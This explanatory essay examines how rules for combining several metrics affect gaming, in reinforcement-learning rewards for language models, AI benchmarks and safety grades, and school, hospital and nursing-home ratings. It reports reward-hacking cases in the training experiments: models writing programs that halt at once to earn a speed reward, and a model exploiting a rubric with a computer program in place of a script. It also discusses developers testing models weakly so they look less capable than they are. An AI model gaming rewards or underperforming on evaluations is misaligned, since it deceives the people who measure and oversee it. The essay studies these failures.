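The gate's advantage nearly vanished when the problems were very hard for the model, since a model loses little by guessing when its serious attempts seldom succeed. The smaller Llama model solved about 6% of one set before training. After training with a side reward, it solved 17.2% under the average and 17.9% under the gate, compared with 20.1% after training on correctness alone.

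In programming, the main reward required a program to pass every test, and the side reward was for speed. When any program that finished within 60 milliseconds received the side reward, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.350 under the average and 0.595 under the gate, close to the 0.593 for correctness alone. The programs written under the gate also ran somewhat faster, with a mean runtime of 434 milliseconds instead of 486. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program could meet, the model trained under the average wrote programs that stopped immediately, and its pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 under the gate. These experiments did not include the minimum.

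All the side rewards were artificial, and correctness was easy to check. The results support a gate most clearly when a developer has one main goal and can measure it accurately. They provide less evidence about cases with several equally important goals, which the method doesn't handle.

### Earlier soft conjunctions

Two years earlier, Zihao Wang and co-authors (2024) had proposed a softer way to combine rewards in *Transforming and combining rewards for aligning large language models*. They applied a log-sigmoid function to each reward before adding the results:

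reward = log σ(r₁ − c₁) + log σ(r₂ − c₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here c₁ and c₂ are reference levels. The function σ turns each reward into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the answer is good enough in that respect. A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so if the two judgements are independent, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good enough in both respects.

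This produces a soft conjunction because raising a reward that is already far above its reference level adds almost nothing to the total, while lowering one that is far below keeps reducing it. Suppose one answer's rewards are 4 above the first reference level and 2 below the second, and another answer's are 1 above both. A plain sum of these differences gives both answers 2. The log-sigmoid sum gives the uneven answer −2.15 and the balanced one −0.63.

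*Multi-Reward Hacking* shows that this advantage disappears when each reward is simply 0 or 1. Under the log-sigmoid rule, with the settings Li and colleagues used, an answer scores −4.25 if it reaches neither goal, −2.25 if it reaches one and −0.25 if it reaches both. Each success adds exactly 2, as in a plain sum, so GRPO's standardisation makes the two rules identical. In their experiments, the log-sigmoid rule collapsed in the same way as the average.

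Dropping the logarithm and multiplying the two values of σ would make the second success worth more than the first, but the theorem would still apply because one success would still earn more than none. With rewards of 0 or 1, the geometric mean equals the minimum, so one success earns no more than none. A soft conjunction therefore needs graded metrics to fall between the additive and conjunctive rules.

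Researchers have also combined several reward models that measure the same goal into ensembles. As with other noisy metrics, one model's large overestimate can raise the average score much more than the minimum. Coste and co-authors (2024) found that ensembles reduce the harm from optimising a reward too hard. Eisenstein and co-authors (2024) found that they reduce gaming but do not eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

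### Gates on essential criteria

A rubric can have several gates. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images and scored its answers on criteria marked as essential or additional. An answer earns the weighted sum of its scores, but the total drops to 0 if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, so extra detail cannot make up for a wrong answer.

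The gate is stricter than it appears because the method first stretches the scores on each criterion to increase the differences between answers to the same question. If every answer is already above a set threshold, the lowest score becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. An answer that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria can therefore drop to 0.5 on both when the group's best score on each is 0.99. The gate counts these as two partial failures and gives the answer nothing.

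The method raised the average over 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data, compared with rewarding only a correct final answer. This doesn't show that the gate helped, because the method also added the rubrics, the stretched scores and a specially trained judge. Yu and colleagues did not compare the gate with a plain weighted sum of the same criteria.

Their work on the judge is more informative, since Lv and colleagues had found that hard gates did worse than a sum when the judge made mistakes. The judge was right on 71.7% of criteria before it was trained and 95.0% afterwards. Where possible, the judge only copied a value out of the answer, and a program compared that value with the correct one, which the judge could not see. On answers designed to fool it, the judge gave undeserved credit on 21.2% of criteria without the program and 18.0% with it.

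One answer described at length how a power station makes steam but never named the boiler, which the question asked for. A judge working alone gave it full credit, but with the program, the judge found no name to copy, so the answer earned nothing. But a trained judge that was right on 95% of criteria got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers, so a gate would still sometimes reject good answers or admit bad ones.

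### Vetoes

A veto works like a gate but requires the absence of a fault instead of the presence of a success. Most answers usually pass it, so the model can still learn from the differences between them. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use vetoes against tricks that appear during training. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.1. If the model has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites it or adds a new one that forbids the trick. The reward is then

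reward = (share of all criteria met) × (1 if the answer breaks no veto, otherwise 0)

In one example, a user asked for a script for a sports broadcast. The rubric required only that the answer be a script, and the model replied with a computer program. The judge then added a veto criterion requiring a broadcast script. An answer that meets nine of ten criteria and fails only a veto criterion scores 0.9 under a plain average and 0 with the veto.

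The researchers tested the veto by training one model with it and another with the new criteria averaged in with the rest. Both versions left out a second part of CARE that adds criteria for quality. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on two instruction-following tests.

| Criteria and combining rule | Arena-Hard-2.0 | Arena-Hard-2.0, adjusted for style | InfoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed criteria, averaged | 2.0 | 1.9 | 81.2 |
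| New criteria, averaged | 3.4 | 5.1 | 80.8 |
| New criteria, with vetoes | 5.3 | 9.3 | 82.9 |
| New criteria, with vetoes but no reference answer | 4.4 | 5.7 | 77.4 |

The veto improved all three results by 1.9 to 4.2 points, and it also improved every measure on a third test, FollowBench. This is better evidence for a veto than the image experiments provide for a gate. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, though, because the judge writes new criteria in response to each model's answers, so the two models were probably scored on different rubrics by the end.

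The CARE paper points out that a veto also magnifies the damage from a badly chosen criterion. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about tricks when it had a reference answer, but with only 67.1% without one. The model trained without reference answers still beat the one trained with fixed criteria on Arena-Hard-2.0, but did worse on InfoBench and FollowBench.

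## How AI benchmarks and safety ratings combine their metrics

Public evaluations of AI have several levels. A program may have to pass many tests to solve one task, a benchmark covers many tasks, and an index combines several benchmarks. The rule for combining results can change from one level to the next, so an index that is additive overall may contain strict conjunctions.

### A weighted average of strict tests

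The company Artificial Analysis ranks language models with its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine benchmarks, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Knowledge work, coding, science and a general category each count for a quarter of the total.

| Benchmark | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | A rating for success, analysis and presentation in office projects |
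| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | A weighted score, but 0 if the code fails any blocking check |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Passing every test |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Correct answers (10%) and few false ones (5%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Passing every test |
| CritPt v2 | 10% | A correct answer |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | A correct answer |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | The share of objectives completed, but 0 if the model breaks any guardrail |
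| GDP.pdf | 5% | Meeting every criterion |

At the top level, high scores on some benchmarks can offset low scores on others without limit, so a model that scores zero on both coding benchmarks could still reach 75. But the five benchmarks that use a gate or an all-or-nothing rule make up half the total weight. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, an answer that meets 12 of 13 criteria scores zero.

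Adding benchmark scores together at the top level of the index weakens the gates within the benchmarks. A guardrail in AutomationBench-AA is a condition that is true when a task starts and that the model must keep true. The benchmark has 657 tasks and a weight of 5%, so one violation lowers the index by less than 0.01 points. A model that broke a guardrail on every task would lose at most 5 points, and it could regain them by solving another third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science. The HDI has the opposite structure, with an additive rule within education and a stricter rule at the top level.

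AA-Omniscience scores models by adding a metric for accuracy to one for hallucination. Guessing instead of declining to answer can raise a model's accuracy, but it also raises its hallucination rate. Since accuracy has twice the weight, guessing raises the combined score if accuracy rises by more than half as many points as the hallucination rate.

A single total can hide large differences between a model's category scores. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists the scores behind Mistral Large 4's total of 26.0 as 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The total is the average of the four, so ten more points in any category would add 2.5. The minimum is 13.0 and the geometric mean is 23.7. Ten more points in science would raise the geometric mean by 3.6, while ten more in knowledge work would raise it by only 1.3, so scoring by geometric mean would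 give the developer more reason to work on the weakest category.

### Grades for AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates nine companies. Seven experts examine 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and give letter grades for each domain. They choose their own weights, and the institute averages their assessments.

Anthropic has the best overall grade, a C+, although it got a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for extreme risks from future AI systems. Converting its six domain grades to numbers and weighting them equally gives an average of 2.55, close to the published score of 2.66. The institute appears to round grades down, which could explain the difference.

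If the lowest domain decided the grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Under the average, only xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral fail. Existential safety is the lowest domain, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies, so the lowest-domain grade would depend on existential safety alone. Meta, with an average of 1.32, would get the same F as Mistral, with 0.33.

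When the overall score is an average, a company can raise it by improving wherever improvement is easiest. The institute lists ways for each company to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and advises several of them to publish a whistleblower policy, among other things. Such a policy may be a real improvement, but it is probably much easier to produce than a credible plan for controlling future systems. According to the institute, reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' conduct, which makes their commitments an unreliable proxy for what the companies do. Companies cannot calculate exactly how much a new policy would raise their score, because the experts weigh the evidence at their own discretion and their individual grades are confidential.

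### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers' safety frameworks are closer to a conjunctive rule. A typical framework sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities in each of several risk areas, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model avoids extra safeguards only if it stays below every threshold. A model that reaches the cyberattack threshold therefore needs safeguards even if it knows little biology, whereas averaging across the risk areas could exempt it.

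Here the developer benefits from a low result, so gaming means making a model look less capable than it is. The developer could do this by testing the model without the tools or instructions that bring out its full ability. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for how openly companies disclose this part of their testing. Under a conjunctive rule, a developer would have to keep the result low in every area where the model would otherwise cross the threshold.

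But the cost model assumed that the evaluator sets and enforces the thresholds, and here the developer does both. A conjunctive rule offers little protection if the developer can change or ignore a threshold, which may be easier than gaming the tests. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain limits, which its reviewers called "moving goalposts". It also found that some frameworks lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to decide. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisory group, and xAI has no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a release decision.

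### Pass rates and severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass/fail proportions. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. A pass rate is an additive rule that counts every failure as equally harmful, so a model can make up for a dangerous answer with a safe answer to a much less serious question.

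The review also proposes adjusting for how often each kind of request occurs in real use:

adjusted frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Requests not refused, per 100,000 of all kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
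| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The last two results differ from the published ones, which do not follow from the formula.

The average refusal rate is 89.6%, so the model would pass an additive test with a threshold of 85%. It would fail a conjunctive test with the same threshold because of violence and, narrowly, sexual content. Violence has the lower refusal rate of the two, but the model answers about six times as many sexual requests. Violence still causes more total harm if each answered violent request does more than about six times as much damage as a sexual one. An evaluator therefore needs both frequency and severity to set sensible weights or thresholds, and most of these benchmarks provide neither.

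### One set of results, two scores

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) shows how much the rule for combining metrics can change a result. The benchmark has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, bank records and earlier reports. A typical task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. A grading program checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

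If sᵢ is the score on task i, from 0 to 1, and there are N tasks, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two totals as

Partial credit = 100 × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

Both totals add up the tasks, but full completion requires the model to satisfy every checkpoint in a task. The table shows results for three models that could take several actions per step. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the average score on the tasks a model did not finish.

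| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Average score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |

For the same work, Claude Opus 4.8 gets more than half the available credit when partial completion counts and about a fifth when only full completion counts. Second place also depends on the rule, because GPT-5.5 is only 0.6 points ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial credit and is 5 points behind it on full completion.

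The ranking also reverses at the top. *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a paper from the developer of Qwen-CUA-Max, reports 21.2% full completion and 53.3% partial credit for the model, which is slightly better than Opus 4.8 on the first score and slightly worse on the second. Neither model has a clear lead, because the gap in full completion is smaller than one task out of 108 and different teams ran the tests.

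A developer would gain much more from the extra work needed to finish a task if judged on full completion than if judged on partial credit. Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task and GPT-5.5 about $26. Opus 4.8 earned only 11% more partial credit but finished 58% more tasks.

Full completion is a less informative measure for models that are far from finishing. No model in the comparison finished any of the longest tasks, which take a person more than 163 minutes, so partial credit could separate the models on these tasks but full completion could not. *OSWorld 2.0* introduced partial credit because a pass/fail score is the same for an agent that makes no progress and one that forgets a final check. Its main ranking still uses full completion.

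*AgentTime* (2026) lists both a partial score and a stricter full-pass rule for three other agent benchmarks: AssistantBench, Agents' Last Exam and TUA-Bench. It lists only a weighted sum of pass/fail checks for PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a research paper.

### When one test is wrong

SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, takes its tasks from real problems in open-source software. A solution counts only if it passes every test chosen for the task, including tests that check whether existing features still work. The result therefore depends on the quality of every test.

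Suppose a task has 20 tests, and one of them requires a particular error message that the instructions never mention. A correct program with a different message passes 19 tests, which scores 95% if the tests are averaged but 0 if all of them must pass. A developer whose model was exposed to the tests or the official solution can still pass all 20. The faulty test therefore penalizes honest developers and rewards gaming, by 5% of the task's score under averaging and by the full score under the all-tests rule.

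A test that is too lenient usually does less damage when entrants must also pass all the others. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grading program checks only the places along the way, an agent could get credit for a driving route. Under partial-credit scoring, the agent would keep those points whatever else it got wrong, whereas under full-completion scoring it would benefit only if it also satisfied every other checkpoint.

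The benchmark's designers looked for both kinds of fault. Two people completed each task independently, and several AI agents then attempted it to reveal solutions the designers had not expected. Where a strict check rejected harmless formatting differences, the designers made the check more flexible, clarified the instructions or removed the task. If a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, one that wrongly rejects a correct solution would reduce its partial credit by about 4 points out of 100 and remove all of its credit for completion. The tests therefore need to be checked more carefully when the scoring rule is stricter.

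An agent can also pass every checkpoint and still cause harm that no checkpoint covers. For example, it can upload a software project successfully but leak a secret access key stored in one of the files. *OSWorld 2.0* covers such side effects in separate safety reports, while AutomationBench-AA includes its guardrails in the score.

### The average in AGI scores

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a percentage score for progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. The score is the arithmetic mean of a system's ratings in ten areas of human cognition. A reply, *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), argues that this mean is a fragile indicator of generality because strong areas can compensate for weak ones. It recommends power means with lower exponents, including the geometric mean (p = 0) and harmonic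 mean (p = −1). Its headline measure summarises the results over a range of exponents.

GPT-5 scores 58% on the arithmetic mean and 24% on this measure. The gap comes only from how each treats uneven results. A hypothetical system that scores 64 in nine areas and 0 in the tenth shows how much one area can affect the result.

| Rule | Tenth area at 0 | Tenth area at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57.6 | 57.7 |
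| Geometric mean | 0 | 42.2 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 8.8 |
| Minimum | 0 | 1 |

A complete failure in one area barely lowers the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is too sensitive to such a failure, since a single point in the tenth area lifts it from 0 to 42. A developer who could fake that point would gain far more than from faking any other. Summarising over many exponents reduces this jump but does not remove it. Zimbabwe's income caused the same problem in the HDI.

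Which measure is better depends on what the percentage is for. The arithmetic mean reasonably summarizes how much of the ten abilities a system covers, but a lower exponent is more suitable for judging whether it could do work that needs all ten together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* acknowledges that no single number, including its own, can fully capture general intelligence. The dispute is about measurement and provides no evidence on whether the choice of formula would change how developers train their models.

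### Whether developers respond to the rule

Evaluators expect gaming. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 4 September that private test sets now made up 40% of its index, twice the share in version 4.1, partly to prevent gaming. Version 4.3 raised the weight on private tasks or answers to 45%. Hiding questions makes each metric harder to fake, as drawing them at random from a private collection can, but it doesn't change the additive rule.

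Some developers have also optimised for a particular leaderboard. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, and a handful of companies privately tested several versions of a model there without disclosing it. Repeated attempts can raise a company's best result by chance alone. But users vote on the whole answer, so this isn't evidence of how developers behave when an evaluator adds up separate metrics or uses only the lowest one.

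Changes in the AI Safety Index are even harder to interpret. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with a more detailed safety framework, among other improvements. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. They may have been responding to the law rather than to the index, let alone to the way it averages grades.

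None of these cases shows developers responding to the combining rule. The training experiments show that a language model's behaviour can depend strongly on how its rewards are combined, but an index is not a training reward. Developers decide which benchmarks to work on, and they may care more about customers or one prominent test than about the index's formula.

Benchmarks that publish two scores could help fill this gap. GDP.pdf reports the share of answers that meet every criterion as its main result and the average share of criteria met as a secondary one. A faster rise in the main result would not by itself show that developers were aiming at it, because all-or-nothing scores often rise quickly once a model meets most criteria. A better test would compare similar benchmarks that differ only in which score they put first, and use private tasks to check whether developers' models improve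 in different ways.

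## Schools, hospitals, nursing homes and car safety tests

Schools and hospitals had published ratings long before AI developers did, so researchers have had time to compare the scores with what happened to pupils and patients. Four rating systems cover much of the range between additive and conjunctive rules. Texas rated each school by its weakest result. The English health service rated hospitals mainly on a few key targets. The US government adds and subtracts stars to rate nursing homes. An institute funded by American car insurers gives awards only to cars that do well in every crash test.

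### Texas: the weakest group decides

In the 1990s Texas gave its schools one of four ratings, from Exemplary to Low-Performing. The Texas Education Agency's *Accountability Indicators and Standards 1994 to 2002* lists the share of students who had to pass the state tests for a school to earn each rating. The standards applied to all students together and to each student group separately.

| Rating | 1995 | 1997 | 2000 | 2002 |
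|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplary | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recognized | 70% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Acceptable | 25% | 35% | 50% | 55% |

Schools also had to keep dropout rates low and, until 2000, keep attendance at 94% or more. But a school below the lowest pass-rate standard could avoid the bottom rating if it had improved enough, and the state waived the attendance standard when a school would have received the bottom rating because of attendance alone.

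*School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) explains that from 1995 a school received the rating of its lowest combination of indicator and student group. The groups were white, African American, Hispanic and economically disadvantaged pupils, and a group counted only if it made up at least 10% of the school. With five indicators and four groups, a high school could face up to twenty requirements. Suppose the four groups at a school had mathematics pass rates of 90%, 85%, 82% and 45% in 2000. The average is 75.5%, but the school would have been rated Low-Performing because the 45% pass rate was below the 50% minimum.

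In over 90% of cases the lowest result was in mathematics. In those cases a school could raise its rating only by raising its mathematics result, even if it could have raised reading or writing more easily.

Within each group, however, the rating used a pass rate, so one pupil's pass could offset another's failure, but marks above the pass mark did not raise the rate. Schools therefore had most reason to help pupils close to the pass mark in the weakest subject and group. *Teaching to the Rating* (Reback, 2006), a working paper published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2008, used records of individual Texas pupils to calculate how much each pupil's result mattered to the school's rating. Pupils did better than expected when their score was particularly important to the rating. Low achievers also did better in mathematics when many of their classmates' mathematics scores mattered,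 but relatively high achievers did not.

This is mostly specialisation, since the favoured pupils may really have learned more. Reback found signs of both broad changes in teaching and narrow attempts to help particular pupils. However, coaching pupils on familiar test questions would produce the same pattern, and Texas released the questions after every exam and changed the content little between 1994 and 1999.

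### Removing pupils from the count

A school could also raise its pass rate by keeping weak pupils out of the test. Pupils in special education could be exempt, and schools had some say over who was placed there. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, compared changes in exemption rates between student groups within the same school, and between schools with different incentives, and found a moderate amount of strategic exemption. Deming and colleagues cite other research which found that schools held low-performing pupils back in ninth grade, so that they did not take the tenth-grade exam on time, or encouraged them to drop out.

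Exempting pupils from tests works unusually well for gaming a conjunctive rule because it can raise many metrics at once. A poor Hispanic pupil who would fail reading, writing and mathematics lowers the pass rate in each subject for all pupils, for Hispanic pupils and for disadvantaged pupils. Exempting that pupil raises all nine rates. As the cost model showed, a conjunctive rule gives much less protection when one trick works on every metric.

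How well exemption works also depends on the pass rate. Take a group of 100 pupils that is 2 points below its standard. The school can close the gap by teaching two failing pupils to pass, whatever the standard is. The number it would have to exempt instead varies:

| Pass rate now | Standard | Failing pupils to exempt |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 40% | 5 |
| 78% | 80% | 3 |

With 38 passes, the school needs to shrink the group to 95, and with 78 it needs to shrink it to 97. Exempting one failing pupil raises the pass rate by about p/n, where p is the current pass rate and n is the size of the group, while teaching one to pass raises it by 1/n. Exemption is therefore about twice as effective near the Recognized standard as near the Acceptable standard.

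### The same rule, with opposite results

This arithmetic may help explain the most important finding from Texas. Deming and colleagues followed 887,713 pupils from ninth grade, which they entered between 1995 and 1999, into college and work. Within each school, they compared year groups that were at risk of a particular rating because the state had raised its standards with year groups that were safe. To limit the effect of gaming on the data, they assigned each pupil to their first high school, even if the pupil later moved or fell behind.

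They estimated each school's risk of the bottom rating by multiplying the groups' chances of reaching the standard and subtracting the product from 100%. In their worked example, the chance is 81.2% for black pupils, 95.3% for Latino pupils, 88.7% for disadvantaged pupils and 100% for white pupils. The product is 68.6%, so the risk is 31.4%. The published example gives 23.4%, which does not follow from these figures. Multiplying the chances is valid only if the groups' results are independent, but many pupils belong to two groups. If all the results rose and fell together, the risk would be only 18.8%, the risk for the weakest group.

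The pressure to avoid a Low-Performing rating did real good:

| Outcome | Average for all pupils | Effect of the pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Passed tenth-grade mathematics on time | 76% | +0.8 points |
| Attended a four-year college | 28% | +0.6 points |
| Earned a bachelor's degree | 13% | +0.37 points |
| Earnings at age 25 | $17,700 | about +1% |

The gains went almost entirely to pupils who had done badly in eighth grade. Mathematics pass rates in these schools had begun to rise before the risk appeared, so part of that gain may have another cause. College attendance and earnings had not been rising beforehand, and a school cannot easily fake what its former pupils earn years later.

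At schools close to the higher Recognized rating, by contrast, the pressure had no effect on test scores, and low-scoring pupils took fewer mathematics credits, got less education and earned less as adults. Deming and colleagues describe these losses as large and present strong but not conclusive evidence that gaming caused them, with schools moving weak pupils into special education so that their scores would not count.

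The combining rule was the same at both thresholds, so it cannot explain why one group of weak pupils gained and the other lost. At the lower threshold, schools had so many failing pupils that teaching them was probably the more practical way to pass. At the higher threshold, schools were only a few pupils short of a better rating, and exempting those pupils was comparatively easy. The lower standard also started at only 25% and rose by about 5 points a year, so it probably stayed within reach of most weak schools and discouraged them less than a distant threshold would have.

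The state's own figures were much more favorable, with the eighth-grade mathematics pass rate rising from about 58% to 91% in six years. But a study that Deming and colleagues cite found that the tests became easier between 1995 and 1998, and others found that scores improved little or not at all on tests that had no consequences for schools. The within-school comparison avoids part of this problem because an easier test affects every school in the same year.

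### English hospitals: a few targets above the rest

From 2001 the English National Health Service (NHS) gave each hospital trust, the body that runs one or more hospitals, a rating from zero to three stars. Ambulance services and other health bodies soon received ratings too, and by the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 organisations. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how the ratings condensed about 50 kinds of targets into one score. A small set of key targets, mostly about waiting times and money, counted first, followed by a wider "balanced scorecard" of other indicators.

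The key targets worked much like a gate, though not a perfectly strict one, because the ratings distinguished narrow misses from serious ones. The government published the ratings to shame poor performers, and managers of failing trusts could lose their jobs. Successful trusts faced less inspection.

Reported performance improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Ambulance services had had a target since 1996 to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some reached only 40%. After this became a key target in 2002–03, the slowest service reached nearly 70%. By March 2003 almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned admission. In the three UK countries without star ratings, the share of waiting patients who had waited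 that long was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

Some of this was faked. The government's health inspectorate found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. In accurate records, the number of calls falls gradually as response times get longer. The altered records had a spike at eight minutes and a gap just after it. Only calls classed as life-threatening counted towards the target, and the share that services put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. As with exemptions in Texas, a service could in principle improve its result by changing which calls counted, although different local practices could also produce such a range.

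To meet the four-hour target, some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period in which the government measured waiting times. Others kept patients outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, because the measured wait began only when patients entered the hospital. Those ambulances could not answer other calls while they waited. A separate target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

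Patient surveys provide a rough check on the emergency figures. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 acute hospital trusts officially saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but the 8-point rise in the survey figure suggests the improvement was partly real, even though the official figures exaggerated the final result.

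### Harm outside the targets

The clearest harm came from one hospital's eye department. It met its target for new outpatient appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. A parliamentary committee reported that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

New patients really did get earlier appointments, and nobody had to falsify a record, so this counts here as specialisation rather than gaming. It did severe harm because the scorecard left out follow-up appointments, which were important. Bevan and Hood use "gaming" more broadly, to include any cut in performance where targets do not apply. As the theory of unmeasured goals predicts, no rule for combining the existing targets would have protected follow-up patients, but a target for their appointments might have.

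Clinical quality was mostly missing in the same way. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the *BMJ*, compares good measures such as waiting times to dials. It calls measures such as death rates "tin openers", because they can prompt an inquiry but give many false alarms. For much of clinical quality, there were no usable data. A study that Bevan and Hood cited found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. The rating could hide a scandalously poor service in a three-star hospital or an excellent one in a hospital with no stars.

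Adding a metric for deaths would have created other problems. Only about 2% of patients die in these operations, so one more death can change a surgeon's yearly result dramatically. Anecdotal evidence suggests that surgeons became reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their death rates were made public, although these patients often had the most to gain from surgery. Under a conjunctive rule, many good hospitals would also fail because the metric is so noisy.

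Estimates of how common the cheating was depend on who investigated. Auditors who visited 41 trusts in 2002 found reporting errors in 19 but deliberate misreporting in only three, or 7%. An earlier inquiry found that nine trusts had wrongly altered their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Five of the nine cases came to light only after outside pressure. Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and no one audited it systematically, so neither the 7% figure nor the one-third figure for ambulance services is a reliable estimate for the NHS as a whole.

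Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody could know how much of the improvement was genuine. But LSE, Bevan's university, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had no doubt that the approach worked in England because managers concentrated on waiting times, which fell sharply and steadily. Both judgements can be right, because a strict target can reduce the waits it covers while staff falsify some records and neglect other patients.

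### Nursing homes: stars for self-reported results

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. The rating is closer to an additive rule. It starts with the stars a home earns from health inspections, which outsiders carry out. Under the formula that CMS adopted in July 2022, a home gains a star for a five-star result on staffing and loses one for a one-star result. Its result on the quality measures adds or subtracts a star in the same way.

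A home with three stars from inspectors can therefore reach five overall if it gets the top result on both other parts. A home with one star from inspectors can gain at most one more, so high scores on the other parts can't lift it above two. Improving from two stars to four on quality measures doesn't change the overall rating, but improving from four to five adds a whole star, so the incentive to improve is strongest for homes just below the five-star mark. Additive ratings can therefore have thresholds too, if they convert each metric into a few steps before adding.

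Many quality measures come from assessments that a nursing home's own staff complete. For the first decade, homes also reported their own staffing levels, until CMS switched to payroll records in 2018. Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, studied homes in California and found that higher ratings were associated with higher profits. Their model flagged more than 6% of the homes as likely to have inflated their self-reported results. This was a statistical estimate, and no audit confirmed that particular homes had lied.

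Later research checked homes' reports against hospital bills. Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of Nursing Home Reporting of Major Injury Falls*, identified about 150,000 falls that caused serious injuries between 2011 and 2015. Homes had reported only 57.5% of them. In 2025 the inspector general of the US health department similarly found that homes had not reported 43% of falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay. Some omissions may be careless rather than deliberate, but both kinds make a home look safer, and families who rely on the star ratings may choose a dangerous home.

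Homes could also change which residents were counted. CMS measures how many long-term residents receive antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep people with dementia quiet and which raise their risk of death. The measure excludes residents with schizophrenia, for whom the drugs are a normal treatment. Some homes recorded schizophrenia without good evidence, which removed those residents from the measure. In 2023 CMS announced audits of these diagnoses. A home that fails an audit drops to one star for quality measures for six months, whatever its other results, so the audit is in effect a gate against this one form of gaming.

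All this is consistent with nursing homes gaming the measures that are easiest to manipulate, since changing a form is much easier than hiring nurses or passing an inspection. But the studies of falls measure how many injuries homes fail to report, not whether homes near a five-star threshold fail to report more of them than other homes do.

### Car safety: the side nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gives its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, only to cars that meet its requirements in every category. The categories and required results change from year to year. Car makers use the awards in advertising.

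In 2012 the IIHS introduced a test in which the outer quarter of a car's front end hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. The institute tested the driver's side, partly because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. Makers strengthened their cars, and more cars earned good ratings.

In 2016 the IIHS reported passenger-side tests of seven small sport utility vehicles that all had good driver-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson protected a front passenger well enough for a good rating. Three of the others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. Some makers had visibly reinforced only the driver's side. The sample was small, but it shows that a vehicle with a good driver-side rating could still protect a front passenger poorly.

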